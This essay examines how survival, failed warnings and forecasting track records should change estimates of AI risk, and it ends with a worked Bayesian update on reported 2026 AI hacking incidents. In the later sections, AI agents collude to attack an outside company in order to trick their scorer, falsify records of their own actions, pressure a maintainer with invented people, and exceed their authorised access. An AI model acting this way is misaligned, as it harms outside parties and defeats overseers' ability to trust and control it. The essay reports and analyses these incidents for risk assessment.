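The deadlier the event, the more the record understates it. If *Q* is 100%, every surviving planet has a clean record, whatever *P* was.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes this conclusion, arguing that unobservable histories do not bias survivors' estimates in the way that missing data biases an ordinary survey. John Leslie's story of a firing squad shows why someone might think so. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner could not have observed the other outcome, but still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss, because survival is much more likely if they did.

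The views lead to different conclusions about AI. Suppose someone gives even odds to two theories, one on which AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction each year and one on which it has no chance. If survival counts like any other evidence, the probability of surviving the four years since ChatGPT came out in November 2022 is 0.9⁴, or 0.656, under the dangerous theory and 1 under the safe one. If only worlds with survivors count, the probability is 1 under both theories.

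An intermediate view is to reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who lives at any point in the period. Under the dangerous theory, of every 100 worlds with people in them at the start, 90, 81, 72.9 and 65.6 still have people at the end of each successive year. The last count is 16% of the sum of all five, while under the safe theory it would be 20%, so the ratio is 0.80. Jessica Taylor argued in *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* (2023) that reasoning as a random observer does not support an anthropic shadow either, and the calculation is consistent with this as long as it includes people who lived before any extinction.

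| View of survival | Likelihood ratio | Dangerous theory after four quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| It counts like other evidence | 0.66 | 40% |
| Reason as a random person from the whole period | 0.80 | 44% |
| Count only worlds that have survivors today | 1 | 50% |

The first view seems right, for the prisoner's reason. The last view implies that people would learn nothing about a supposed 10% annual risk even by surviving it for a thousand years, which is very hard to believe. But the choice of view matters little here, because hardly anyone thought that the AI of the last four years had a 10% yearly chance of causing extinction. At 1% a year, surviving those four years lowers the estimate from 50% to 49% on the first view and leaves it unchanged on the last. Mowshowitz is therefore right to warn that being alive should not reassure us much, and his warning does not depend on the anthropic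 shadow.

Humanity's long survival puts a useful limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall calculated in 2019 that if natural causes had a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year, the chance of our species lasting its 200,000 years would be less than one in a million. They judged that observer selection was unlikely to change the result much. They also warned that our survival doesn't put the same limit on the risk from dangers our ancestors never faced, which include AI.

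Most of the catastrophes covered by the risk claim would leave plenty of people to record them. If an AI helped someone kill a million people, billions of others would know about it. The anthropic shadow hides almost none of those cases, so it cannot explain why they have not occurred. A forecaster who expects several disasters on that scale for every extinction should therefore count their absence fully as evidence, whatever view they hold of survival as evidence.

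## Judging the forecaster separately from the claim

When a predicted disaster does not happen, people can change their minds about the danger and about the forecaster who warned of it. Their opinion of the forecaster matters a great deal because few people can check the arguments about AI themselves, so most have to decide whom to believe.

Suppose a reader would put some long-run risk at 2%, but a forecaster puts it at 50%. The reader thinks the forecaster's judgement is equally likely to be reliable or worthless, so takes the average, 26%. One of the forecaster's short-term warnings then fails badly, and the reader's trust drops from 50% to 10%. The reader's estimate falls to 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 2%, or 6.8%, even if the failed warning had nothing to do with the long-run risk. A second reader who reached 26% by studying the evidence has no reason to make the same change.

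How much a missed prediction should lower our trust in a forecaster depends on the probability they gave. Someone who warns of fifty separate dangers, at 2% each, should expect 49 of them not to happen. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that this forecaster is reliable and that such harms happen in only one case in a thousand, whatever anyone warns. Then 49 misses lower the probability that the forecaster is reliable to 28%, and a single hit raises it to 89%. A critic could truthfully describe the same record as 49 false alarms out of 50. If a forecaster gave 90%, though, a single miss should remove most of our trust in them.

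Many forecasters don't state a probability. In March 2025 Anthropic told the American government that it expected "powerful AI", able to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* found that Anthropic's wording elsewhere ranged from "we expect" to "could", and concluded that it most likely meant a chance of about 50%. Redwood, an AI safety group, put the chance at 6%. It would call Anthropic's forecast false if, by the start of July 2027, AI is clearly unable to automate AI research, other scientific research done at a computer, or most remote office work. If that happens, someone who now trusts the two forecasts equally should lower their trust in Anthropic's from 50% to about 35%. If the forecast comes true, they should raise it to 89%. Redwood says that one miss at 50% shouldn't change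 anyone's mind too much, but that people who made the forecast should admit the miss and update.

### When a warning is worth its cost

A warning can be justified even if the harm will probably not happen. The usual rule is to take a precaution when:

probability of the harm × loss the precaution would prevent > cost of the precaution

If evacuating a town costs $20 million and would prevent $2 billion of harm in a flood, officials should order it whenever the chance of a flood is above 1%. When the chance is just above 1%, following this rule will lead to about 99 false alarms for every flood.

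The rule leaves out how false alarms affect people's response to later warnings. Suppose a false alarm today would lead a tenth of residents to ignore the next evacuation order, which will come when the chance of a flood is 10%. If everyone followed that order, the evacuation would be worth $180 million (10% × $2 billion, minus its $20 million cost), so losing a tenth of that value costs $18 million. Including this later loss, today's alarm has an expected cost of nearly $38 million, and officials should issue it only if the chance of a flood is above about 1.9%. The journalist Kevin Roose thinks people are similarly discounting warnings about AI because companies keep releasing systems that don't end the world.

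The rule is also too easy to satisfy when the possible loss is human extinction, because almost any probability multiplied by eight billion lives will outweigh the downsides of almost any precaution. The argument then has to be about whether the probability has any support and whether the precaution would reduce it.

A famous study seems to show that prophets lose little support after a false alarm. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, describes a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who predicted that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue the believers. According to the book, when neither came, the group kept its beliefs and began to seek converts for the first time. The case helped launch the theory of cognitive dissonance, about how people cope with evidence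 that conflicts with their beliefs.

The archives contradict this account. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, used newly unsealed papers to show that the group had sought converts well before the date, that Martin later recanted and that the group soon dissolved. The researchers had also interfered with the group, with Riecken posing as a spiritual authority and members of the team inventing psychic messages. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* adds that researchers and their paid observers made up a third of the group. It quotes the historian Aaron Gulyas, who thinks Kelly overstates the damage to the theory because Martin and her closest followers became more committed to UFOs in general. Kelly's findings and Gulyas's point can both be true if the believers gave up the dated prophecy but kept the vaguer belief behind it.

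Studies of other groups support Kelly. Failed predictions weakened conviction in a Bahá'í sect and reduced recruiting among Jehovah's Witnesses. Many scholars still hold that religious groups usually survive a failed prophecy, a view Kelly had already attacked in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2023). One reason for the mistake is *survivorship bias*, since a collapsed group leaves nobody to interview. Kelly checked the five cases of survival in one influential review and found that two of the groups had fallen apart at once, a third had lost many members, and nobody could establish what happened to a fourth. Someone who sets a date for disaster should therefore expect to lose much of their audience when the date passes, including some of their most committed supporters.

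### The record of past prophets of doom

Many people dismiss warnings about AI because, they say, prophets of doom have always been wrong. Scott Alexander complains on Astral Codex Ten that intelligent people keep giving him versions of this argument, most recently that people once feared coffee, coffee turned out to be safe, and so AI will be safe too. The conclusion doesn't follow logically. The argument makes more sense as a claim about a *reference class*, a set of similar past cases that gives a starting probability for a new one, but it is hard to decide which cases are similar.

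If the reference class is forecasts of human extinction, every one has failed, but anyone alive to check the record would have to find that. Most of these forecasts also have little in common with the claim about AI risk. Many are religious. Others are fears that specialists rejected, such as the fear that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole, which led to a 2008 lawsuit to stop it. Physicists broadly agreed that the collider was safe, but AI researchers have no similar agreement about AI.

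A closer match comes from the early Cold War, when the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that unless something unforeseeable happened, the twentieth century would end with humanity extinct, reduced to barbarism or united under one government. He was a serious thinker writing about a real danger, and many readers found the argument convincing. None of the three outcomes had happened by the end of the century. Anyone nearly certain of catastrophe from AI should take Russell's mistake seriously, because it is easy to overlook a possible future.

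The wider class of warnings about disasters that kill millions includes some that came true. Epidemiologists warned about a new pandemic for years before Covid-19 arrived. Few people call them prophets of doom, because we mostly keep that name for people whose warnings failed, so the phrase "prophets of doom have always been wrong" is partly true by definition. We remember the warnings that didn't come true, which is a selection effect in the opposite direction from the one Kelly found, where we remember the cults that survived.

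*The doomers were right*, by algon33, argues that many smaller warnings about new technology were correct too. Machines put textile workers out of work, books reduced people's ability to recite long poems from memory, as Socrates feared, and revolutionaries met in coffee houses. The essay accepts that the benefits were usually larger and the damage smaller than the critics expected. But its examples are hand-picked from a very large number of warnings, and it gives some of them more credit than they deserve. Revolutionaries meeting in coffee houses doesn't mean that someone who said coffee houses would destroy society was right, just as deaths from hunger since 1968 don't make Paul Ehrlich's forecast of mass famine correct.

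A reference class gives a starting estimate, which other evidence can change. Suppose one in 1,000 forecasts of the end of civilisation is correct, and serious support among specialists is 50 times as common for correct forecasts as for wrong ones. A forecast with that support then has odds of 50 to 999, or a probability of about 5%. Getting from one in 1,000 to 20% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 250. Nobody can measure these numbers, because there are no confirmed successes to study. But a poor record among past forecasters can justify only a low starting estimate, not a refusal to look at the evidence.

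### How well people forecast AI

The best evidence on who forecasts AI well comes from panels that answered the same questions in advance. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 experts and superforecasters on 172 questions, 38 of which now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across that question and three benchmarks, the superforecasters assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts.

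These figures show how much the reader's trust should shift. The product of the experts' four probabilities is about 65 times the product of the superforecasters'. If the questions were independent, the odds of trusting the experts over the superforecasters on AI progress should rise by that factor. But all four questions depended on how quickly language models improved, so they were closer to a single test, and the ratio for a typical question is only about 3.

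Other results in the tournament suggest an even smaller shift. Experts on climate technology also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, and they were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The AI experts' success may therefore come partly from a general optimism among experts about technology in their own fields. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical individual in either group did worse than a simple forecast of no change.

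A later and broader comparison supports the same conclusion about AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The table shows some of the comparisons.

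| Question | What most forecasters in the group expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Length of task that AI completes with 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with help from AI, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
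| AI solves an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium problems | About 2054 (AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024) | 2026 |
| Large effects on national output and employment | Not yet | Not yet |

Todd had some stake in the result, having argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, but the scoring includes Todd's own misses. For FrontierMath, Todd predicted a top score of 32% by the end of 2026, about a third of what models had reached by September. Todd also gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a great open problem by the end of 2027. The post attributes the low benchmark forecasts to two mistakes. Todd placed many forecasts halfway between the fast trend since 2024 and the slower one before it, and treated a rise from 2% to 4% as equal to one from 10% to 12%, when it is better compared to a doubling from 10% to 20%. Todd had corrected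 both mistakes by the end of 2025, and the later forecasts were more accurate.

Some forecasts of AI progress have been accurate, and others have been too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a survey in which the median forecast for AI's score on FrontierMath, a math benchmark, at the end of 2025 was 40%. The actual score was 40.7%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where AI scored 20 percentage points above the median forecast. Even *AI 2027*, which predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures, expected the largest AI company to be earning only $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

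People who judge forecasters by famous quotations get a different impression. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the unsigned website AI Forecast Ledger, tracks the "loudest" public predictions. By August 2026 it had settled five and marked four as missed, all because they predicted too much too soon. One was the forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025. A year after that deadline, Claude was writing more than 90% of Anthropic's own code, as Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026). This fits Todd's rule of thumb that what company leaders promised within six months tended to happen in six to 18 months. Bold claims get the most attention, so a list of them makes forecasters in general look more excitable than they are.

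### A sceptic's record

Sceptics who predicted that the AI business would fail have a poor record of their own. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Dan Luu, a software engineer who writes about the accuracy of predictions, checked the record of the AI sceptic Luu had seen people cite most. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and argued that the big technology firms were pushing AI because they no longer knew how to grow. Luu points to the companies' accounts, which show that Meta's revenue grew by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026. Alphabet's grew by 15% in 2025 and Microsoft's by 17%. The other predictions Luu checked fared about as badly, and Luu sums up the result as "one wrong prediction after another".

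Luu treats a bad record and bad reasoning as separate faults, since a forecaster can have sensible reasons and be unlucky, or be right every time for reasons that make no sense. Luu thinks Zitron also reasoned poorly. Zitron relied on an outside firm's estimate of Facebook's visitors, which Meta's own figures contradicted, and even a real fall in visitors would not have shown that the company was dying. Someone could still say that Meta is dying slowly, but that is the "off on timing" defence again, and they would need to give a date.

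Luu has been just as hard on enthusiasts. An earlier review of well-known futurists, including Ray Kurzweil, found that most of their predictions were wrong (Luu, 2022). Luu noticed that the poor predictors tended to explain everything by one big idea, such as environmental doom or near-infinite wealth, and seldom examined their past errors. They picked out a few successes and used them to promote their next predictions. This suggests checking whether forecasters in the AI debate have published their own misses and changed their methods afterwards. Todd and *AI 2027* have both done so.

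Zitron's record has almost no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. He predicted that the industry would stop growing, so his failure makes one version of the technical plateau less likely. It doesn't weaken the position of a sceptic who expects AI to become very powerful and remain under control.

### Whether skill on capability carries over to harm

Dylan Matthews, a former journalist, argues that people who worried about AI risk deserve more credit. After attending a conference of effective altruists in 2015, he wrote that the movement's interest in AI risk was a speculative distraction from global poverty. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) calls that judgment a serious mistake and says he now trusts the people who predicted transformative AI, and its dangers, "much, much more". They expected rapid progress before the invention of the transformer, the design behind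 today's language models, and some have kept forecasting well. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected in 2024 that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026. When Matthews wrote, it was on course for $650 billion to $700 billion.

Matthews works for a foundation that funds AI safety, and nearly all of these successes concern capability or money. But they can still justify a large rise in estimated total risk. If a sceptic in 2015 thought AI had a 10% chance of becoming extremely powerful, and that there was a 20% chance of catastrophe if it did, the total risk was 2%. Raising the first figure to 80% brings the total to 16%, even if the sceptic trusts worried people's views on the second figure no more than before.

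It is harder to decide whether their record should also change the second figure. One argument for changing it is that some of them predicted the form the trouble would take. After the Hugging Face break-in, *How prescient was the early AI safety community?* (2026) used Claude to grade several early texts. Claude judged that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and an essay Yudkowsky drafted in 2006 were mostly right about the shape of the problem and mostly wrong about the shape of the technology. If so, these writers predicted the harm better than they predicted how AI would work. But the paper did not vet Claude's assessments, and it chose the texts just after their best prediction had come true.

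The counterargument is that a pioneer and a well-calibrated forecaster need different qualities. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, compares Yudkowsky to the first person to take seriously the theory that Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory. That person deserves credit for noticing the possibility, but may not be the best judge of whether it is true. People can be early because they are overconfident, and they may grow attached to their idea. Garfinkel also recalls that the young Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to kill everyone within about a decade, much like his later forecast about AI. Garfinkel admits picking the examples that came to mind, without checking whether they were typical.

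Even Yudkowsky's defenders in the discussion would not simply adopt his probability of doom. One replied that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for original thinkers, and that people should use Yudkowsky to decide which ideas deserve attention, not to set exact probabilities. Another thought he had been the best person to listen to on AI risk for about a decade from 2004, but would accept "we're probably doomed" from him and not "99% chance of doom". Garfinkel answered that there is no longer much doubt that AI risk deserves attention, but a great deal depends on whether the risk is 5% or 99%.

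A forecaster can also be right about a harm and wrong about a capability. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, correctly predicted AI's rise in mathematics in July 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI's abilities, called it "pure fantasy", according to Todd. Yet Marcus also predicted in December 2022 that chatbots would cause deaths, and says that this has since happened more than once. A few deaths were much easier to predict than a catastrophe, though, because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots.

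How much a good record of predicting AI's abilities should raise our trust in someone's predictions of harm depends on how closely the two skills go together. Suppose a strong record raises the chance that someone is a good judge of AI's abilities from 50% to 75%. If good judges of ability have a 60% chance of also being good judges of harm, and poor ones have a 40% chance, then the chance that this person is a good judge of harm rises only from 50% to 55%. It would rise to 75% only if the two skills always went together.

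In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their beliefs about long-term risks. This is a crude test, because the questions covered hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons as well as AI, and the results don't show who will be right in 2100. Still, the finding counts against both sceptics who appeal to the general skill of superforecasters and worried people who claim that good forecasters agree with them.

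Forecasts of actual misconduct or harm are a better basis for trust, though few have resolved. In *Conditional Trees*, the worried experts gave about twice as high a probability as the sceptical superforecasters that a leading laboratory would report deception by its own AI. One has since done so, which roughly doubles the odds in favour of the experts on questions of that kind. However, the forecasters who underestimated AI's abilities were right that it would not yet have large effects on output or employment. Some of them might have got that wrong if they had known how capable AI would be, since it is natural to expect such abilities to change the economy quickly. Anyone predicting how soon a new ability will lead to harm could likewise expect the effects too early.

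## A full worked update: AI hacking ability in 2026

In 2026 AI systems became roughly as good as professionals at some kinds of hacking. Companies released these systems in stages, and outside investigators examined what went wrong, so there is enough evidence to apply every step of the procedure to this milestone. People expected that criminals or governments might use such systems to do enormous damage, or that the systems might attack someone without being told to.

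### What people had predicted

Forecasts of AI's hacking ability were too low. In November 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, estimated that this ability was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8 times a year. By February AISI had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, which implies nearly sixfold growth a year. The next models from Anthropic and OpenAI "substantially exceeded" even that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations...* Forecasters had also underestimated how well AI would do on the hacking test Cybench.

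Hardly anyone had given a date or a probability for the harm. According to the newsletter post *5 Takes on Mythos*, the International AI Safety Report, an overview of the research, still discussed AI hacking in largely hypothetical terms in 2025. That October, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk of catastrophe from the company's models acting on their own as "very low, but not fully negligible". METR agreed that the risk was low in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Neither document ruled out smaller incidents.

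The closest thing to a numerical forecast of unprompted hacking is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 question about whether developers would try to disable an AI that sought power by hacking or other means. The worried group gave this a 30% chance by 2030, and the sceptics gave it 5%. Both groups also said how high they would put the long-run risk if this happened, so their answers can help check likelihoods that people choose now.

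### The spring releases

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes how the company gave the model only to selected organisations that could use it to secure their software. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser, and that the consequences could be severe if such abilities spread.

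Within weeks there was a backlash. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported in May that many security specialists had been calmer than governments. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) found that early users still needed people to direct the models and check their results. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who had made an alarmed video about the model, later gave even odds that its abilities had been overstated, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

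Part of the disagreement arose because hacking takes two skills: finding a flaw in software and turning it into a working attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, mostly of the second skill, and put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 large organisations recorded about 3.6 times as many serious flaws as in a typical month of 2025, but they had also begun to spend much more on looking for them. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

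Some sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many tests, and that its launch had not led to catastrophe. Epoch AI found that several of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, or tests that both models had nearly mastered. The lack of catastrophe after GPT-5.5's launch is therefore good evidence about a system somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview.

On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026). METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and judged it roughly on trend, but the tasks were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on what the model could do.

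### The July incidents

On 8 July OpenAI began a hacking test with tens of thousands of AI agents, some of which were mistakenly given tasks that had no solution. METR found that about 1,200 agents began to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Most did so mainly to learn how the program that scored their work operated, so that they could trick it. They joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions.

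Later that month AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure a maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no real-world harm from the actions, but said several attempts had come close to succeeding.

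Anthropic also searched its own records. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a set-up error had connected it to the internet.

### Whether the year was uneventful

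By early December 2026, no known attack by these systems, or by people using them, had caused mass harm. This counts against anyone who expected a disaster within months of release. There was still misconduct by the AI itself, because agents had attacked an outside company without instructions to do so.

Few people predicted the July break-in in detail. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) lists five things she was wrong about when she joined METR's investigation. She had not expected so many agents to be involved, to send each other so many messages, or to try so hard to falsify their records. She had also assumed their goal was to steal the answers, and she was surprised that some risked failing their own tasks to help the others.

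Cotra says the incident "feels like" more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to an AI takeover, which would begin with agents taking over an AI company. One commenter on her post offers a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete a task and found that communicating and hiding information helped. Both may be right, since the old stories about machines that pursue a goal too literally also involve an AI that is only trying to finish its task. But these agents were trying to pass a test, and METR's account contains no evidence that they were seeking lasting power.

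### Why METR judged the risk to be low

In August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", a change that a security blogger highlights in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company's argument in its own *Risk Report* (2026) includes the claims that its models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that the misconduct it knows about would do little harm, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the rest.

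In METR's October review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or to alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but made no redactions.

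A verdict of "low" is weak evidence if the same methods would probably have produced it even if the risk had been higher. The verdict also applies only to the models Anthropic had in July, because a system that is harmless because it lacks ability may become harmful as it improves. In November METR published a separate review with much more access to the company, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. METR's main reason for reassurance may therefore not hold for long.

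### The calculation

The update uses two observations. No mass harm had followed by December, and agents attacked an outside company without being asked to. All the likelihoods here are illustrative rather than measured.

Suppose the probability of no mass harm by December was 0.90 if the risk claim is true and 0.99 if it is false. The first figure is high because most people who accept the risk claim expect the worst harm later, from stronger systems. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.99, or about 0.91. Suppose also that the probability of an unprompted attack on an outside company was 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.

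If the observations are independent given whether the claim is true, the combined ratio is 0.91 × 2, or about 1.82. A reader who began the year at 20% had odds of 0.25, which become 0.25 × 1.82 = 0.455, a probability of about 31%. A reader who began at 0.12%, the median among the sceptics in the 2023 project, moves to about 0.22%. Both readers' odds have nearly doubled, but the readers are no closer to agreeing about the danger.

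A sceptic could choose very different likelihoods. The sceptic might say that if the risk claim were true, there was a 30% chance that the spread of expert hacking ability would have caused mass harm by now, so the absence of mass harm had a probability of only 0.70. The sceptic might also say that almost any capable system would attack outsiders under the conditions of the July tests, and give the attack a probability of 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.90 if it is false. With these figures the estimates fall. The table also includes a reader who accepts the first set of figures for the absence of harm and the sceptic's for the attack.

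| Reader's likelihoods | No mass harm: if true / if false | Unprompted attack: if true / if false | Combined ratio | 20% becomes | 0.12% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.90 / 0.99 | 0.60 / 0.30 | 1.82 | 31% | 0.22% |
| Sceptic | 0.70 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.90 | 0.75 | 16% | 0.09% |
| Mixed | 0.90 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.90 | 0.96 | 19% | 0.12% |

The sceptic's figure of 0.70 is fair for the claim that releasing such a model would probably lead to disaster within months, but too low for the general risk claim, which covers a much longer period and much stronger systems. With 0.90 instead, the estimate rises if the attack was more than 1.1 times as probable under the risk claim as under its denial, and otherwise it falls or stays the same.

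The sceptic has a better case about the attack. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. Some of its agents wrongly believed that they could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope, and some of OpenAI's had impossible tasks. An AI with no lasting harmful goal might break rules in that position. But AISI found that agents sometimes took unauthorised action even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. That makes 0.90 look too high for a world in which the risk claim is false.

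According to a critic's list that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic made a similar defence in a letter to Congress but later retreated from it. Anthropic had written that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. This explanation has some independent support in those cases, because Claude had been told that nothing outside the test was real. It fits the OpenAI agents less well, because they recognised that they were exceeding their task. If misconfiguration is the cause, such attacks should stop once developers set up their tests correctly, which people can check.

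### Likelihoods chosen after the fact

Anyone who chooses likelihoods in December already knows what happened, and can adjust them until they produce the answer that felt right beforehand. The best protection is to use figures that someone wrote down earlier. In 2023 the worried group's median estimate of the long-run risk was 20%, and it would have been 30% if developers had tried to disable a costly, power-seeking AI. The sceptics' median would have risen from 0.12% to 0.20%. Both changes imply a likelihood ratio of about 1.7.

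The agreement is striking because the two groups started so far apart. It suggests that a ratio of 2 for the Hugging Face attack is somewhat high but not unreasonable. With a ratio of 1.7, the reader who started at 20% moves to about 28% instead of 31%. The comparison is rough because it combines separate group medians and the groups were forecasting a narrower kind of catastrophe. The break-in also only partly met the question's conditions, so it should probably count for less.

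Another check is to ask how the same reader would have updated after a year without an unprompted attack. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, such a year has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 / 0.7, or 0.57, and a 20% estimate should fall to 12.5%. Few worried people would have accepted so large a reduction in January. They might reply that they had thought such an attack unlikely in any one year, and choose 0.06 and 0.03. With those figures, an attack still doubles the odds, but a year without one lowers a 20% estimate only to 19.5%. A reader may use either pair, as long as they would also have applied it to a year without an attack.

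The strength of the evidence also depends on how the event is described. "Hundreds of agents cooperate to attack Hugging Face" is so specific that nobody gave it a meaningful probability, while "An AI does something alarming in 2026" is so broad that both sides would have expected it. A worried reader can make the evidence look stronger by choosing a description that closely fits their theory, and a sceptic can make it look negligible by choosing a broad one. "Agents attack an outside company unasked" is a reasonable middle course, but that wording was also chosen after July, when the outcome was already known.

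### Counting the same evidence twice

The calculation leaves out AISI's test and the four incidents that Anthropic found. Doubling the odds again for each of these two records would take the reader who started at 20% to about 65%, but that would be a serious mistake because the incidents have common causes. They all happened in hacking tests of models without the usual safeguards, and both of the July tests involved GPT-5.6 Sol. Once people knew about the Hugging Face attack, another such incident was much less surprising, whether or not the risk claim is true.

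The counts within each incident can mislead in the same way. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face shared messages and recruited one another, so they were not 700 independent tests of whether AI attacks people. Most of the 19 actions in AISI's test came from a single sustained effort by one agent.

AISI's result still adds some evidence, because most of the misconduct came from another company's model. If the result has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 after accounting for the first incident, the reader's estimate rises from 31% to 35%. The 1.2 is a guess, but a ratio slightly above 1 is easier to defend than ignoring the test or counting it in full.

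### The months when nothing happened

People notice incidents and forget quiet months. Suppose an unprompted attack on an outside organisation has a 7% chance of happening in any month if the risk claim is true, and 3% if it is false. Over a year, the chance of at least one is then about 58% under the claim and 31% under its denial, close to the 0.6 and 0.3 used earlier. But "at least one" discards some of the evidence. Both of the July incidents fell in one month, so if we leave aside the cases in which Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, the first eleven months of 2026 contain one month with an attack and ten without. The likelihood ratio is:

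(0.07 / 0.03) × (0.93 / 0.97)¹⁰ = 1.53

Combined with the absence of mass harm, this raises the reader's estimate from 20% to about 26%. Each quiet month is weak evidence, but ten of them together cancel about half the effect of the bad month.

The rate of misconduct also depends heavily on what people count. In AISI's exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or one per 47,000 transcripts. It later searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as severe. Only 9.2 million of those showed enough signs of internet access to need a closer look, so the result is less reassuring than the total suggests. The first search had also missed an incident, so the true count may be higher.

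Luck affects the count too. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August, writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that the company's lack of an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack is "partly a matter of luck". If that is right, we can't tell from a few months of incidents which company's models are safer.

### Whether safeguards explain the quiet

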